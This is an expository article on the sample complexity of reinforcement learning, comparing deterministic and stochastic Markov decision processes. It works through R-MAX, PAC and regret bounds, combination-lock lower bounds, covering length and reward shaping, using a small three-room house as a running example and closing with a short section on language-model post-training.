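# Sample complexity of reinforcement learning in deterministic and stochastic Markov decision processes

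## What the two settings are and how learning cost is counted

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn to make a sequence of decisions by trying actions and observing the rewards that follow. Theorists study how much experience the agent needs before it acts well. This depends largely on whether the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

The smallest case is a choice between two actions with unknown payoffs. If the payoffs are exact numbers, the agent tries each action once and knows which is better. If each action is instead a coin flip that pays 1 for heads, and the coins land heads with probabilities 1/2 and 1/2 + ε, the agent needs many more trials. The average of m flips typically misses the true probability by about 1/√m, so m has to reach the order of 1/ε² before the error is smaller than the difference between the coins. No method can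 avoid this requirement. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2012) restates the known result that, for some constant c, c/ε² flips of each coin are too few to tell the two apart reliably. *Finding a most biased coin with fewest flips* (2012) gives a simple method that comes close to this limit. With n coins, the best of them ahead by ε, the agent flips each one (4/ε²)·log(n/δ) times and picks the coin with the most heads, which is the right choice with probability at least 1 − δ. For two coins, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 1,500 flips per coin, compared with one trial per action when payoffs are exact.

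### The model

The standard model for sequential decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the agent sees a state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state. The probabilities of the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action. In the episodic version, the agent starts again after H steps, where H is the horizon. S is the number of states, A the number of actions and K the number of episodes.

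As an example, an agent moves through a house with three rooms (S = 3). Each episode begins in the hall and lasts two steps (H = 2), and in every room the agent can go left or right (A = 2). From the hall, left leads to the red room and right to the blue room, and neither move gives a reward. In the red room, left gives a reward of 1 and right gives none. In the blue room, right gives a reward of 0.6 and left gives none.

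A policy π assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. "Left in the hall, left in red, right in blue" is a policy. The value function V^π(s) is the expected total reward from state s to the end of the episode when the agent follows π. The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π. For the example policy, the Q-value of going left in the hall is 1. For the random policy, which picks every action with equal probability in every state, the same Q-value is 0.5, because the agent then takes the rewarded action in the red room only half the time.

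An optimal policy has the highest possible value from every state, and its functions carry a star. They satisfy the Bellman equation, which Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, give for episodic problems in essentially this form:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V*(s′), where V*(s) is the largest Q*(s, a) over all actions a.

Here r(s, a) is the expected reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′, the sum runs over all next states, and V* is zero once the episode is over. (If the agent can meet the same state at different steps, each function also needs a step index.) Solving the equation backwards from the end of the episode gives a V* of 1 in the red room and 0.6 in the blue room, so in the hall Q* is 1 for left and 0.6 for right. The suboptimality gap in the hall, which is the difference in Q* between the best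 action and the next best, is therefore 0.4. An agent that knew r and P could compute all of this without playing an episode, but a learning agent has to learn it from experience.

### Where randomness can enter

So far nothing in the house is random, but the transitions, the rewards and the starting state can all be. The hall's left door might lead to the red or the blue room with equal probability. Going right in the blue room might give a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, which would leave every Q-value unchanged. An episode might also begin in a room drawn at random.

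It makes sense to treat random starts separately from random transitions, because the agent's actions don't affect the single draw of the starting state and everything after it may be deterministic. Formally, a random start is still a kind of random transition. Belomestny and colleagues note that one can add an artificial initial state that leads at random to the real one.

Papers define "deterministic" differently. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) fixes the transitions, the rewards and the starting state. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization* (Wen and Van Roy, 2013) fixes the transitions and rewards but lets the starting states follow an arbitrary sequence that the agent does not know in advance. *Sharp Variance-Dependent Bounds in Reinforcement Learning*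 (Zhou, Zhang and Du, 2023) uses a similar definition, with a new starting state supplied from outside in each episode.

Other papers allow random rewards. *Near Instance-Optimal PAC Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic MDPs* (Tirinzoni, Al-Marjani and Kaufmann, 2022) defines a deterministic MDP as one with deterministic transitions, a single fixed starting state and noisy rewards. *Agnostic Q-learning with Function Approximation in Deterministic Systems* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2020) also fixes the starting state, and treats exact rewards first and then random ones. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) and *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) use the loosest definition, which requires only the transitions to be deterministic.

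| Work | Next state | Reward | Starting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| Wen and Van Roy | fixed | fixed | arbitrary sequence |
| Zhou and colleagues | fixed | fixed | may vary |
| Tirinzoni and colleagues | fixed | random | fixed |
| Du and colleagues | fixed | fixed or random | fixed |
| Ke and colleagues | fixed | random | random |
| Mhammedi and colleagues | fixed | random | random |

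Specialists also get these details wrong. Wen and Van Roy studied a system with exact rewards and an arbitrary sequence of starting states. Ke and colleagues describe its starting states as deterministic, while Mhammedi and colleagues cite the work as an example of random starts and random rewards.

In a fully deterministic MDP, the state and action determine both the next state and the reward. In an MDP with deterministic transitions, they determine the next state, but rewards and starting states may be random.

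### When a fixed list of actions is enough

Control engineers distinguish open-loop control, in which the controller commits to its inputs in advance, from closed-loop control, in which each input depends on the observed state. In the original house, the list "left, left" earns 1, and no policy does better. Some fixed list of actions is also optimal in any problem where the transitions are deterministic and the starting state is fixed. As Tirinzoni and colleagues note, a deterministic policy then produces the same sequence of states and actions in every episode, so the agent could write down the actions and follow them without observing the states. *Time-Inconsistent Mean-Field Stochastic LQ Problem* (2016) makes the same point in control theory. In a deterministic problem, the initial state and the time determine every state, which turns any closed-loop control into an open-loop one. Random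 rewards make the best list harder to find, but the agent still needs only a list.

Now let the hall's left door lead to either room with equal probability. An agent that checks which room it is in can take the left door and then go left in red and right in blue, for an average of (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8. The list "left, left" earns 0.5 on average, and "left, right" earns 0.3. The best list is "right, right", which avoids the unpredictable door and earns 0.6. Committing in advance therefore lowers the average by 0.2 here and changes which first move is best. *Optimality and Suboptimality of MPPI Control in Stochastic and Deterministic Settings* (2025) attributes such losses to the fact that open-loop optimization accounts for how likely each disturbance is, but not for the controller's ability to react after one occurs.

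A random start has a similar effect. If the episode can start in either the red or the blue room, no single action is right in both. With deterministic transitions, the agent could keep a separate list of actions for each starting state, which is practical for a few dozen starting states but not for a continuous range.

*Adaptive importance sampling for control and inference* (2015) states that noise is the only reason a controller has to depend on the state, but that open-loop controllers fail on unstable systems that need feedback. A list of actions that is optimal in a noiseless simulator can therefore be useless on a physical machine.

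### Sample complexity and regret

Sample complexity is the amount of experience an algorithm needs to return a good policy. Tirinzoni and colleagues formalize this with a common criterion called probably approximately correct (PAC). The agent plays episodes, decides when to stop, and returns a policy. The value of that policy must be within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ. The sample complexity is the number of episodes the agent plays before stopping.

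Conventions for measuring learning cost vary a good deal. *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts steps across all episodes. Du and colleagues count episodes but require the exactly optimal policy. Laidlaw and colleagues also require the exactly optimal policy, but they count steps and require only a 50% chance of success. Notation varies too. T is the horizon for Laidlaw and colleagues, the number of episodes for Ke and colleagues, and the total number of steps in the episodic formulas of Belomestny and colleagues.

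These choices change the count. Suppose an agent in the original house tries the four possible lists of two actions in random order. After two episodes, or four steps, there is a 50% chance that it has found "left, left". It needs four episodes, or eight steps, to be certain of finding it.

Some of the conversions are easy. An episode is H steps. If the transitions, rewards and start are all fixed, one episode gives the exact value of a deterministic policy, so an algorithm with a 50% chance of success can be run m times from scratch and the best result kept. The probability that every run fails is at most 1/2^m, which is below 1% for seven runs. Moving from a near-optimal policy to an exactly optimal one is harder. In the house, every deterministic policy within 0.3 of the optimum is optimal, but in other problems the gap between optimal and suboptimal policies can be arbitrarily small.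 Du and colleagues point out that with random rewards, finding the exact optimum takes on the order of log(1/δ)/gap² trials even for a single decision.

In another family of definitions, the agent runs indefinitely. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, count the episodes in which the agent's policy is more than ε below optimal. Wen and Van Roy use a similar count based on the rewards the agent actually collects, and *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) counts individual time steps instead of episodes.

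Regret measures how much expected reward an agent loses while it is learning. The regret over K episodes is the sum of V*(sₖ) − V^πₖ(sₖ) for k from 1 to K, where sₖ is the starting state of episode k and πₖ is the policy the agent plays in it. An agent in the original house that tries "right, left", "left, right", "right, right" and "left, left" in that order loses 1, 1, 0.4 and 0. Its regret is 2.4, and it stays at 2.4 if the agent repeats "left, left" in every later episode.

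Neither measure replaces the other. Dann and colleagues observe that an algorithm can satisfy a PAC guarantee while falling ε/2 short of optimal in every episode. A regret bound does not distinguish a few terrible episodes from many slightly poor ones, a difference that would matter a great deal in, say, choosing drug treatments. Dann and colleagues also prove that, for small ε, no algorithm can achieve both a finite count of ε-errors and an expected regret that grows more slowly than K on every problem with two coin-flip actions. Intuitively, keeping the count finite forces the agent to abandon an action that looks worse. There is always some chance that this action was better, in which case the agent loses a little in every later episode.

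Converting one kind of bound into the other can also weaken it. Ignoring constants and the horizon, an algorithm that makes about 1/ε² errors larger than ε has regret of at most about 1/ε² + εK over K episodes. Setting ε to about K^(−1/3) minimizes this bound, giving about K^(2/3), whereas algorithms designed for regret achieve about √K. In the other direction, an agent can pick one of its K past policies at random. If the starting states always come from the same distribution, that policy's expected shortfall is the regret divided by K, so regret of order √K yields a near-optimal policy after about 1/ε² episodes, the same rate as for the coins.

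### What the agent can store, and where it can sample

In the tabular setting, there are few enough states that the agent can learn a separate estimate for each state and action (six in the house example). Wen and Van Roy note that without prior knowledge, learning time grows at least in proportion to the number of states, which rules out tabular learning for most practical problems. The alternative is function approximation, where estimates for different states share parameters.

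Theoretical work usually starts from linear realizability, the assumption that the Q-function is a weighted sum of d numbers, called features, which the agent receives for every state and action. In the original house, d = 2 is enough for Q*. The first feature is 1 for going left in the hall or the red room, the second is 1 for going right in the hall or the blue room, and each is 0 otherwise. The weights 1 and 0.6 then reproduce all six values. Some papers assume linearity only for Q*. Others, including the one by Ke and colleagues, assume it for the Q-function of every policy, which is a stronger condition.

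Learning cost also depends on where the agent can collect data. With online access, the agent can only play episodes from the start. With local access, it can also restart from any state it has already visited. With a generative model, it can choose any state and action, and the simulator returns a sampled reward and next state. Learning with online or local access is at least as hard as learning with a generative model, as *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, so a proof that a problem is hard with a generative model also applies to the other two. But a method that works with a generative model may be impossible to run online.

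Determinism narrows the difference between online and local access. If the transitions and the start are fixed, an agent with online access can return to any state it has visited by replaying the actions that led there, which takes at most H steps, so it effectively has local access. Random transitions remove this ability because the same actions may lead to a different state the next time. A random start can also remove it, even when every transition is deterministic. Ke and colleagues warn that, in this case, an agent in a large state space might never see the same state twice during learning.

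## Finite state spaces: one visit against many

In a fully deterministic MDP, an agent that has tried an action once in a state knows the reward and the next state, so it learns nothing by trying that action there again. With S states and A actions, the agent needs to try each of the SA state-action pairs at most once, plus the steps it takes to reach them.

The agent still has to decide where to go next. In R-MAX (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002), the agent keeps a complete model of the environment, including the parts it has never seen, and optimistically assumes that every untried action gives the largest possible reward. It plans the best policy for this model and follows it. Laidlaw and colleagues give a version for fully deterministic MDPs in which the agent also assumes that an untried action leaves it in the same state, where it can collect the maximum reward again at every remaining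 step. After each real step, the agent replaces the model's entry for that state and action with what it observed.

In the three-room house, the largest reward is 1, so at first both actions in the hall have a predicted total of 2. Suppose the agent goes left twice and earns 1. Going left from the hall now has a predicted total of 1, while going right still has 2, so in the second episode the agent goes right and discovers the blue room. From then on, no plan has a predicted total above 1. Once the agent plays "left, left" again and earns the predicted 1, it knows that no plan can do better. This takes three to five episodes, depending on how the agent breaks ties, and it may never go right in the red room.

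The general proof works the same way. The model's value for a state is never too low, because the entries the agent has tried are correct and the others are set to the maximum. If the agent has already tried every entry it uses in an episode, its actual total reward equals the predicted total, which is at least the optimum. So an episode that earns less than the optimum must include at least one new entry, and there are only SA entries. After SA episodes, or SAH steps, R-MAX returns an exactly optimal policy. Neither ε nor δ appears in this bound, though the agent must know the largest reward in advance and be able to compute optimal plans for its model. The online bibliography *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis* credits Koenig and Simmons with an earlier tight analysis of deterministic exploration, from 1993.

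The same count limits the regret. If the total reward of an episode is at most 1, each poor episode adds at most 1 to the regret, so the regret never exceeds SA, however long the agent plays. Zhou and colleagues cite a matching lower bound of order SA for time-homogeneous problems, in which rewards and transitions are the same at every step. If they vary by step, the agent needs a separate table entry for each step, which multiplies S by H. A tree of rooms shows why no algorithm can do better. One action in one of the bottom rooms gives a reward of 1, and all other actions give nothing. Each episode tests only one bottom action, and these actions make up at least half of the table, so the agent goes through on the order of SA episodes without reward before it finds the right one.

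Random starting states make learning only a little harder in this setting. The argument holds from any state, so the regret stays below SA even if every episode starts in a different state. Finding a good policy can take longer, because the agent may have to wait for a rare starting state. If the starting states are drawn from a fixed distribution, converting the regret bound into a sample complexity gives about SA/ε episodes.

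### Why random transitions require repeated visits

When transitions are random, a single visit shows only one of the states an action can lead to. The original R-MAX handles this case by treating an entry as known only after many visits, although one visit is enough to learn the reward, which it assumes is fixed. Brafman and Tennenholtz set the number of visits to at least (4STR/ε)³, where R is the largest reward and T is roughly the number of steps an optimal policy needs before its average reward is close to its long-run value. With S = 100, T = 10, R = 1 and ε = 0.05, this is about 5 × 10¹⁴ visits to a single entry.

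That number is sufficient but far larger than necessary. *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* lists later bounds for discounted problems, in which the reward at each step counts γ times as much as the reward one step earlier.

 That 2018 paper puts R-MAX at order S²A/ε³ and a refinement called MoRMax at order SA/ε², leaving out logarithms and the dependence on γ.

A table of transition probabilities has S²A entries, but the true sample complexity grows more slowly than that, as Jamieson stresses in a University of Washington lecture. A factor of S drops out because the Bellman equation depends on the probabilities only through Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V*(s′), which is a single average for each state and action. Estimating an average of values between 0 and 1 to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, regardless of how many next states there are.

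### A bandit hidden in a small MDP

To prove that the factor 1/ε² is unavoidable, theorists embed a bandit problem (a choice among actions with unknown average payoffs, like the two coins) in an MDP. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple version. The agent starts in a waiting state and then walks down a tree in which every transition is deterministic. At the bottom, every action but one leads with probability 1/2 to a good state, which pays 1 at each remaining step once payments begin, and otherwise to a bad state, which pays nothing. The exception is one action in one bottom state, which leads to the good state with the slightly higher probability 1/2 + ε′. The rewards are fixed, so the only random event in an episode is the transition at the bottom of the tree.

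We can compare this MDP with a twin in which no action has an advantage. An algorithm that is right with probability 1 − δ has to behave differently in the two, and its only evidence comes from trying the favored action. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much one observation helps, on average, to tell two distributions apart. For these two coins it is at most 4ε′² when ε′ is at most 1/4. The agent needs a total divergence of about log(1/δ), and therefore on the order of log(1/δ)/ε′² visits to that action. Any of the bottom actions could be the one with the advantage, and in the twin the algorithm can usually choose at most one of them, so it has to collect this much evidence about nearly all the others. At least a quarter of the states are at the bottom of the tree, and each episode tests one action there, so the algorithm needs on the order of SA·log(1/δ)/ε′² episodes.

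The good state gives reward for a constant fraction of the H steps, so an advantage of ε′ in probability adds about Hε′ to the total reward. Substituting ε/H for ε′ gives SAH²·log(1/δ)/ε². If rewards are scaled so that the total per episode is at most 1, the H² cancels and the rate is SA·log(1/δ)/ε². (Domingues and colleagues use the waiting state for a harder version in which the advantage exists at only one step, which adds a factor of H.) Tirinzoni and colleagues note that Dann, Li and colleagues matched the H² rate with an algorithm in 2019. If each bottom action instead led to the same next state every time it was taken, one visit to each would be enough.

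Ignoring constants and logarithms, a fully deterministic problem with S = 100, A = 4, a total reward of at most 1 and ε = 0.05 takes SA = 400 episodes, while the stochastic one takes SA/ε² = 160,000. Halving ε raises the stochastic count to 640,000 but doesn't change the deterministic count.

For random problems with the same scaling, Zhou and colleagues give an optimal worst-case regret of order √(SAK) over K episodes, compared with SA for deterministic problems. If SA = 400, both expressions equal 400 after 400 episodes, so randomness has not yet increased the worst-case regret. After 160,000 episodes, the regret is 8,000 for the random problem, an average loss of 0.05 per episode, and still 400 for the deterministic one.

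### The current bounds for discounted and average rewards

The sharpest recent results assume a generative model. In *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, Zurek and Chen (2026) analyze one of the simplest methods. The learner knows the rewards, draws n next states for each state-action pair, treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, and solves the resulting MDP. If the transitions were deterministic, n = 1 would reproduce the MDP exactly, with SA samples in total.

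For random transitions and discounted rewards, Zurek and Chen prove that a total of order

SA · log(SA/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

is enough, for every ε up to the largest possible value, 1/(1 − γ). This quantity plays roughly the part of a horizon. They also prove that no method that fixes its number of samples in advance can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Earlier upper bounds either had extra logarithmic factors or held only for a limited range of ε.

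The lower bound also needed new work, because Zurek and Chen found gaps in a 2013 proof by Azar and colleagues. That proof claimed the same rate for estimating Q*, even for learners that choose each sample based on earlier ones. For such adaptive learners trying to find a good policy, the best lower bound Zurek and Chen list has log(1/δ) in place of log(SA/δ), so a small gap remains between the upper and lower bounds.

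Zurek and Chen's main technical problem was that the estimated value function depends on the same samples as the estimated transitions, so the usual error bounds for averages don't apply. An earlier technique handled this by checking a fine grid of possible values, which put the size of the grid inside the logarithm. Zurek and Chen found a quantity that changes monotonically with the value, so they can control the error by checking two endpoints.

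In average-reward problems, the agent runs forever and tries to maximize its long-run reward per step. One bound on the number of samples needed is SAD·log(SA/δ)/ε², where D is the diameter, the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to connect, using the best policy for the trip. A second bound replaces D with B, which is 1 plus the largest difference in long-run total reward between two starting states under optimal play. That difference is never larger than D and can be much smaller. Both bounds are optimal up to constants for learners that fix their samples in advance.

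The constants are large, however. With S = 100, A = 4, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.5 (5% of the largest possible value), the discounted rate without constants or logarithms is 1.6 million samples. With both included, the theorem guarantees success after about 26 billion. These results are a much better guide to how the required number of samples grows than to how many a learner would need in practice, and the same caution applies to the figure of 160,000 episodes.

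### Fixed transitions with noisy rewards

Tirinzoni and colleagues studied the case in between, in which only the rewards are random. They assume the agent knows the transition function in advance. This is a mild assumption, because an agent that knows the transitions are deterministic can learn them in at most SAH episodes, one for each combination of state, action and step, and this number doesn't depend on ε.

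The rewards take more episodes to learn. In the worst case, with rewards not scaled to a total of 1, the agent needs on the order of SAH²·log(1/δ)/ε² episodes. Noisy rewards therefore introduce a factor of 1/ε² even if every transition is deterministic. This bound is lower by one factor of H than the bound for random transitions that vary by step.

Most problems are easier than the worst case, and Tirinzoni and colleagues measure how much easier with the deterministic return gap. For an action in a given state at a given step, this gap is the optimal total reward minus the best total reward of any policy that takes that action there. It includes the reward the agent gave up to reach that state, while the ordinary suboptimality gap covers only the reward lost from that state onwards.

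In the house, suppose that every reward has Gaussian noise with variance 1, and that left in the blue room now pays 0.59 on average, against 0.6 for right. Telling these two apart would take on the order of 1/0.01² = 10,000 visits each. But the agent has no reason to tell them apart, because any policy that enters the blue room is already about 0.4 worse than going left twice. The lower bound of Tirinzoni and colleagues requires visits in proportion to 1/gap², with ε as a floor for the gap. For an optimal action, whose own gap is zero, the smallest positive gap at the same step takes its place when only one action at that step is close to optimal. With ε below 0.01 and constants and logarithms dropped, the requirements are:

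| Action | Best total through it | Return gap | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left in the hall | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Right in the hall | 0.6 | 0.4 | 6 |
| Left in red | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Right in red | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Left in blue | 0.59 | 0.41 | 6 |
| Right in blue | 0.6 | 0.4 | 6 |

The visits add up to 31, but each episode covers two rows, one in the hall and one in a colored room. Nineteen episodes satisfy every row, seven through the red room and twelve through the blue room. An earlier measure based on ordinary suboptimality gaps gives about 20,000.

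Finding the smallest number of episodes that meets all the requirements is a minimum-flow problem from graph theory. Each episode is a unit of flow that leaves the starting state. As many units leave each later state as enter it, and each action has to carry at least its required number of visits. The minimum flow is a lower bound on the number of episodes for any algorithm with the PAC guarantee. It takes into account that an agent with online access must reach a state before sampling an action there, and that one episode can help meet several requirements.

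Tirinzoni and colleagues also give an algorithm, EPRL, that comes close to this bound without computing the flow. It discards an action once the samples show, with high confidence, that no optimal policy passes through it. It alternates between playing the path that visits the largest number of under-sampled actions and playing the remaining policy whose total reward is most uncertain. Choosing paths greedily takes at most on the order of log H times as many episodes as the best possible coverage. With Gaussian noise, the guarantee for EPRL exceeds the lower bound by a factor of about H² times logarithmic terms, which is why they call the result only *near* instance-optimal. The best achievable rate for other common kinds of noise, such as rewards bounded between 0 and 1, is an open question.

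An experiment compared EPRL with BPI-UCRL, an algorithm that is optimal in the worst case, on ten random MDPs with two states, two actions and three steps. When ε was small relative to the smallest gap, EPRL needed several orders of magnitude fewer episodes, because it could stop as soon as it had eliminated the alternatives, long before its estimates were accurate to within ε. When ε was large, BPI-UCRL was better by a factor of up to three.

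## Exploration that stays hard without randomness

The rate of SA/ε² episodes for stochastic problems is the product of two factors. The agent may have to search all SA state-action pairs for the one that matters, which is the exploration problem. It also needs on the order of 1/ε² samples at each pair to judge whether that pair is the one, which is the estimation problem. In a fully deterministic MDP, one sample per pair is enough, so the estimation problem disappears, but the agent may still have to search all SA pairs.

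Exploration and noise can each make learning hard without the other. In a bandit with noisy rewards, the agent can try any of the A actions immediately, but it still needs on the order of A/ε² samples to find one whose expected reward is within ε of the best. With a combination lock, one try shows whether a combination works, but there may be a million combinations to try.

Structural assumptions, such as linear value functions, reduce the part of the rate that depends on S and A. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they leave the 1/ε² factor in place. Determinism removes that factor, but the agent still has to explore.

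### A chain with the reward at the far end

Wen and Van Roy illustrate the search problem with a chain of N states, numbered 0 to N − 1. Each episode starts in state 0 and lasts H = N steps. One action moves the agent forward by one state, and the other moves it back by one or, in state 0, leaves it there. Acting in the last state gives a reward of 1, and all other rewards are 0. The agent has just enough time to collect the reward, and does so only if its first N − 1 actions are all "forward".

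Many algorithms explore this chain without any direction. In ε-greedy exploration, the agent picks a random action with a small fixed probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. (This ε is unrelated to the accuracy ε.) In Boltzmann exploration, it picks actions with probabilities that rise with their estimated values. If all estimates start at 0, they stay at 0 until the agent finds the reward, so until then both methods choose each action with probability 1/2 at every step. An episode succeeds with probability 1/2^(N−1), so the agent needs 2^(N−1) episodes on average, which is 8 for N = 4 and 5.63 × 10¹⁴ for N = 50. In 1,500 episodes on the longer chain, the chance of finding the reward is about three in a trillion.

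Combination-lock problems are hard even without random transitions. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018), which traces these problems back at least to Koenig and Simmons, uses a version where a wrong action sends the agent to a random state. Q-learning moves each estimate toward the observed reward plus the best estimate in the next state. If all estimates start at zero, none of them changes in this version until the agent happens to complete the whole path, just as in the deterministic chain.

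Undirected exploration does much less harm in a bandit than in a combination lock. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), ε-greedy has regret of order K^(2/3) in bandits, where better methods achieve √K, but its regret on a combination lock is exponential in H. Every random action in a bandit tests one of the options, whereas a random action in the lock tests something new only if all the actions before it were right.

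### Optimistic initial estimates

Wen and Van Roy address this by starting every estimate at 1, the largest total reward an episode can bring. If the agent keeps a separate estimate for each state, action and step, then after an episode it replaces the estimate for each action it took with the reward plus the highest estimate in the next state.

As in R-MAX, the estimates are never too low, and every failed episode corrects at least one of them, here by lowering it from 1 to 0. Each entry can fall only once, so at most SAH episodes can fail. For a given horizon, this bound grows linearly with the number of states. For N = 50, it is 5,000. R-MAX shares its entries across steps and needs at most SA = 100 episodes.

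Optimism is harder to maintain when outcomes are random, because the agent has to average many samples and each update with learning rate α keeps only a fraction 1 − α of the old estimate. Suppose the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. Liu and Brunskill (2018), in *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient*, cite a result by Even-Dar and Mansour that the initial estimates must then be so large that what remains of them after all the updates is still about as high as the largest possible value. Liu and Brunskill warn that such estimates lead to extremely aggressive exploration.

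Shared estimates can also destroy optimism. Suppose the agent in the chain uses a single number for the value of "forward" in every state. A few unrewarded forward moves would lower this number, and the agent would stop going forward long before it reached the end. Wen and Van Roy avoid this with optimistic constraint propagation (OCP). The agent keeps every candidate Q-function consistent with its observations and values each action at the highest number any of them assigns to it. In a simulation with N = 50 and 20 features per step, the agent took about 900 episodes to learn the way to the reward, close to the guaranteed maximum of 1,000. The test was favorable because Q* itself was among the features and most of the others were random noise.

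### The worst case

Optimism works in the chain because 2⁵⁰ different lists of actions all pass through the same 50 states. A single observation, such as the fact that "back" in state 0 leads nowhere, therefore counts against a huge number of lists at once. Laidlaw and colleagues prove how bad things can get without such overlap. Some algorithm finds an optimal policy in any fully deterministic MDP, with probability at least 1/2, within

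H · ⌈A^H/2⌉ steps,

where the brackets mean rounding up. And for every algorithm there is a fully deterministic MDP in which it needs at least H · (⌈A^H/2⌉ − 1) steps.

The first half is easy to prove. As in the three-room house, the agent can try the A^H possible lists of actions in random order. After trying half of them, it has found an optimal one with probability at least 1/2.

The second half uses the same kind of tree as the SA lower bound, in which every sequence of actions leads to its own state and only one complete sequence earns a reward. This gives A^H possible MDPs, one for each possible rewarded sequence. Every failed episode looks the same to the agent and rules out exactly one of them. After m episodes, a deterministic algorithm can have found the rewarded sequence in at most m of the MDPs, and it can guess correctly in one more. To be right in half of them, it needs m +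 1 to be at least A^H/2. Randomization doesn't help, because if an algorithm succeeds with probability 1/2 in every one of these MDPs, then for at least one fixed outcome of its internal coin flips it must succeed in half of them.

With four actions and ten steps, the agent needs about 524,000 episodes. Laidlaw and colleagues calculate that solving the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions, would take about 10²⁵ training steps in the worst case. Two standard deep learning algorithms solve this task in under 1.5 million steps, so the worst case poorly predicts what happens in practice.

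The theorem is consistent with R-MAX's guarantee of SA episodes because the tree has (A^H − 1)/(A − 1) states in which the agent makes a decision. For A = 2 and H = 50, that is about 10¹⁵ states, so R-MAX may take up to 2.3 × 10¹⁵ episodes, while the lower bound is 5.6 × 10¹⁴. A bound that is polynomial in S is useful only if S is small. In the tree, optimism only stops the agent from repeating itself, which halves the average search from A^H episodes to about A^H/2. If the final rewards were also noisy, the agent would have to repeat itself, which would multiply the number of episodes to the order of A^H/ε².

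### How long random play takes to see everything

Liu and Brunskill measure how well random play explores a particular MDP by its covering length L. This is the number of steps within which the agent visits every state-action pair at least once with probability at least 1/2, wherever it starts. They take L from Even-Dar and Mansour, who had shown that the learning time of Q-learning is polynomial in L if the other parameters are fixed.

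Laidlaw and colleagues count L in episodes. In a fully deterministic MDP, the agent can play L random episodes, record every reward and next state, and compute the best policy from them. This takes HL steps and succeeds with probability at least 1/2. In the three-room house, random play is equally likely to produce each of the four sequences of two actions, and the agent has to try them all. The chance of that is 38% after six episodes and 51% after seven, so L = 7, whereas an agent that tried each sequence once would need four episodes.

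*Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) compares this to the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to complete a set. The number depends mostly on the rarest item. If a random episode includes the rarest state-action pair with probability μ, L is at least of order 1/μ. In the 50-state chain, μ is 1/2⁵⁰, and the bounds of Laidlaw and colleagues put L between about 4 × 10¹⁴ and 6 × 10¹⁵ episodes.

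This happens because the episodes are short. If an episode had no time limit, a randomly moving agent would reach the last of the 50 states after 49 × 50 = 2,450 steps on average, because a wrong move sets it back only one position. Liu and Brunskill study a chain where the wrong action sends the agent back to the start. Random play then takes on the order of 2ⁿ steps to make n forward moves in a row, however long the episode lasts. An agent that knows the way needs only n steps, so a small diameter does not make random exploration efficient.

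Liu and Brunskill also show that random play works well when every action leading from one state to another has a matching action that leads back with the same probability. Random play is then equivalent to a random walk on an undirected graph, and no state is extremely rare in the long run. Most grid worlds, in which an agent moves between neighboring squares, satisfy this condition, so their covering length stays polynomial in S and A. The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge is closer to the harsh chain, because a fatal mistake sends the player back to the start.

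Random transitions can even make exploration easier. Dann and colleagues consider MDPs in which all actions in a state lead to nearly the same distribution over next states. Random play then visits each state almost as often as the best policy does, and the exponential dependence on H disappears. In the extreme case, actions affect only the immediate reward, and the agent only has to find the best action in each state.

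### Rewards along the way

The covering length depends only on the transitions, but the placement of rewards can matter just as much. Dann and colleagues show this with a deterministic grid world in which the agent has 13 steps, just enough to reach a goal by the shortest path. If only the goal gives a reward, ε-greedy exploration needs on the order of A^H episodes. Adding a small reward every B steps along the path reduces the exponent from H to B, because any suboptimal policy misses one of these rewards or the goal, and the agent can fix that by changing at most B actions.

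When A = 4, B = 3 and the agent acts at random with probability 0.2, the factor in the bound that measures the difficulty of exploration drops from about 3 × 10¹⁷ to about 5 million. But if the small rewards lead to the wrong corner, the agent learns to follow them, gets stuck there, and again needs exponentially many episodes to find the goal.

Language models that learn from a reward for the final answer must search a similar tree. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and every transition is deterministic. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyzes a simplified setting in which each prompt has exactly one correct response, H tokens long, with A possible tokens at each position. If the learner can check only complete responses, the worst-case number of checks grows as A^H. If it can check after each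 token whether the response is still correct, the number grows as HA. For A = 4 and H = 10, A^H is about a million and HA is 40.

A pretrained model needs far fewer attempts than random play to find a correct response. If it produces that response with probability α, it will find it after about 1/α attempts on average. A model that gets each of 50 tokens right with probability 0.9 succeeds about once in 194 attempts, whereas guessing between two options per token would take about 10¹⁵. This is consistent with a controlled study by Zhang and colleagues, cited in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026), which found that training on final-answer rewards worked best on problems that the model could not yet solve reliably but did not find impossible.

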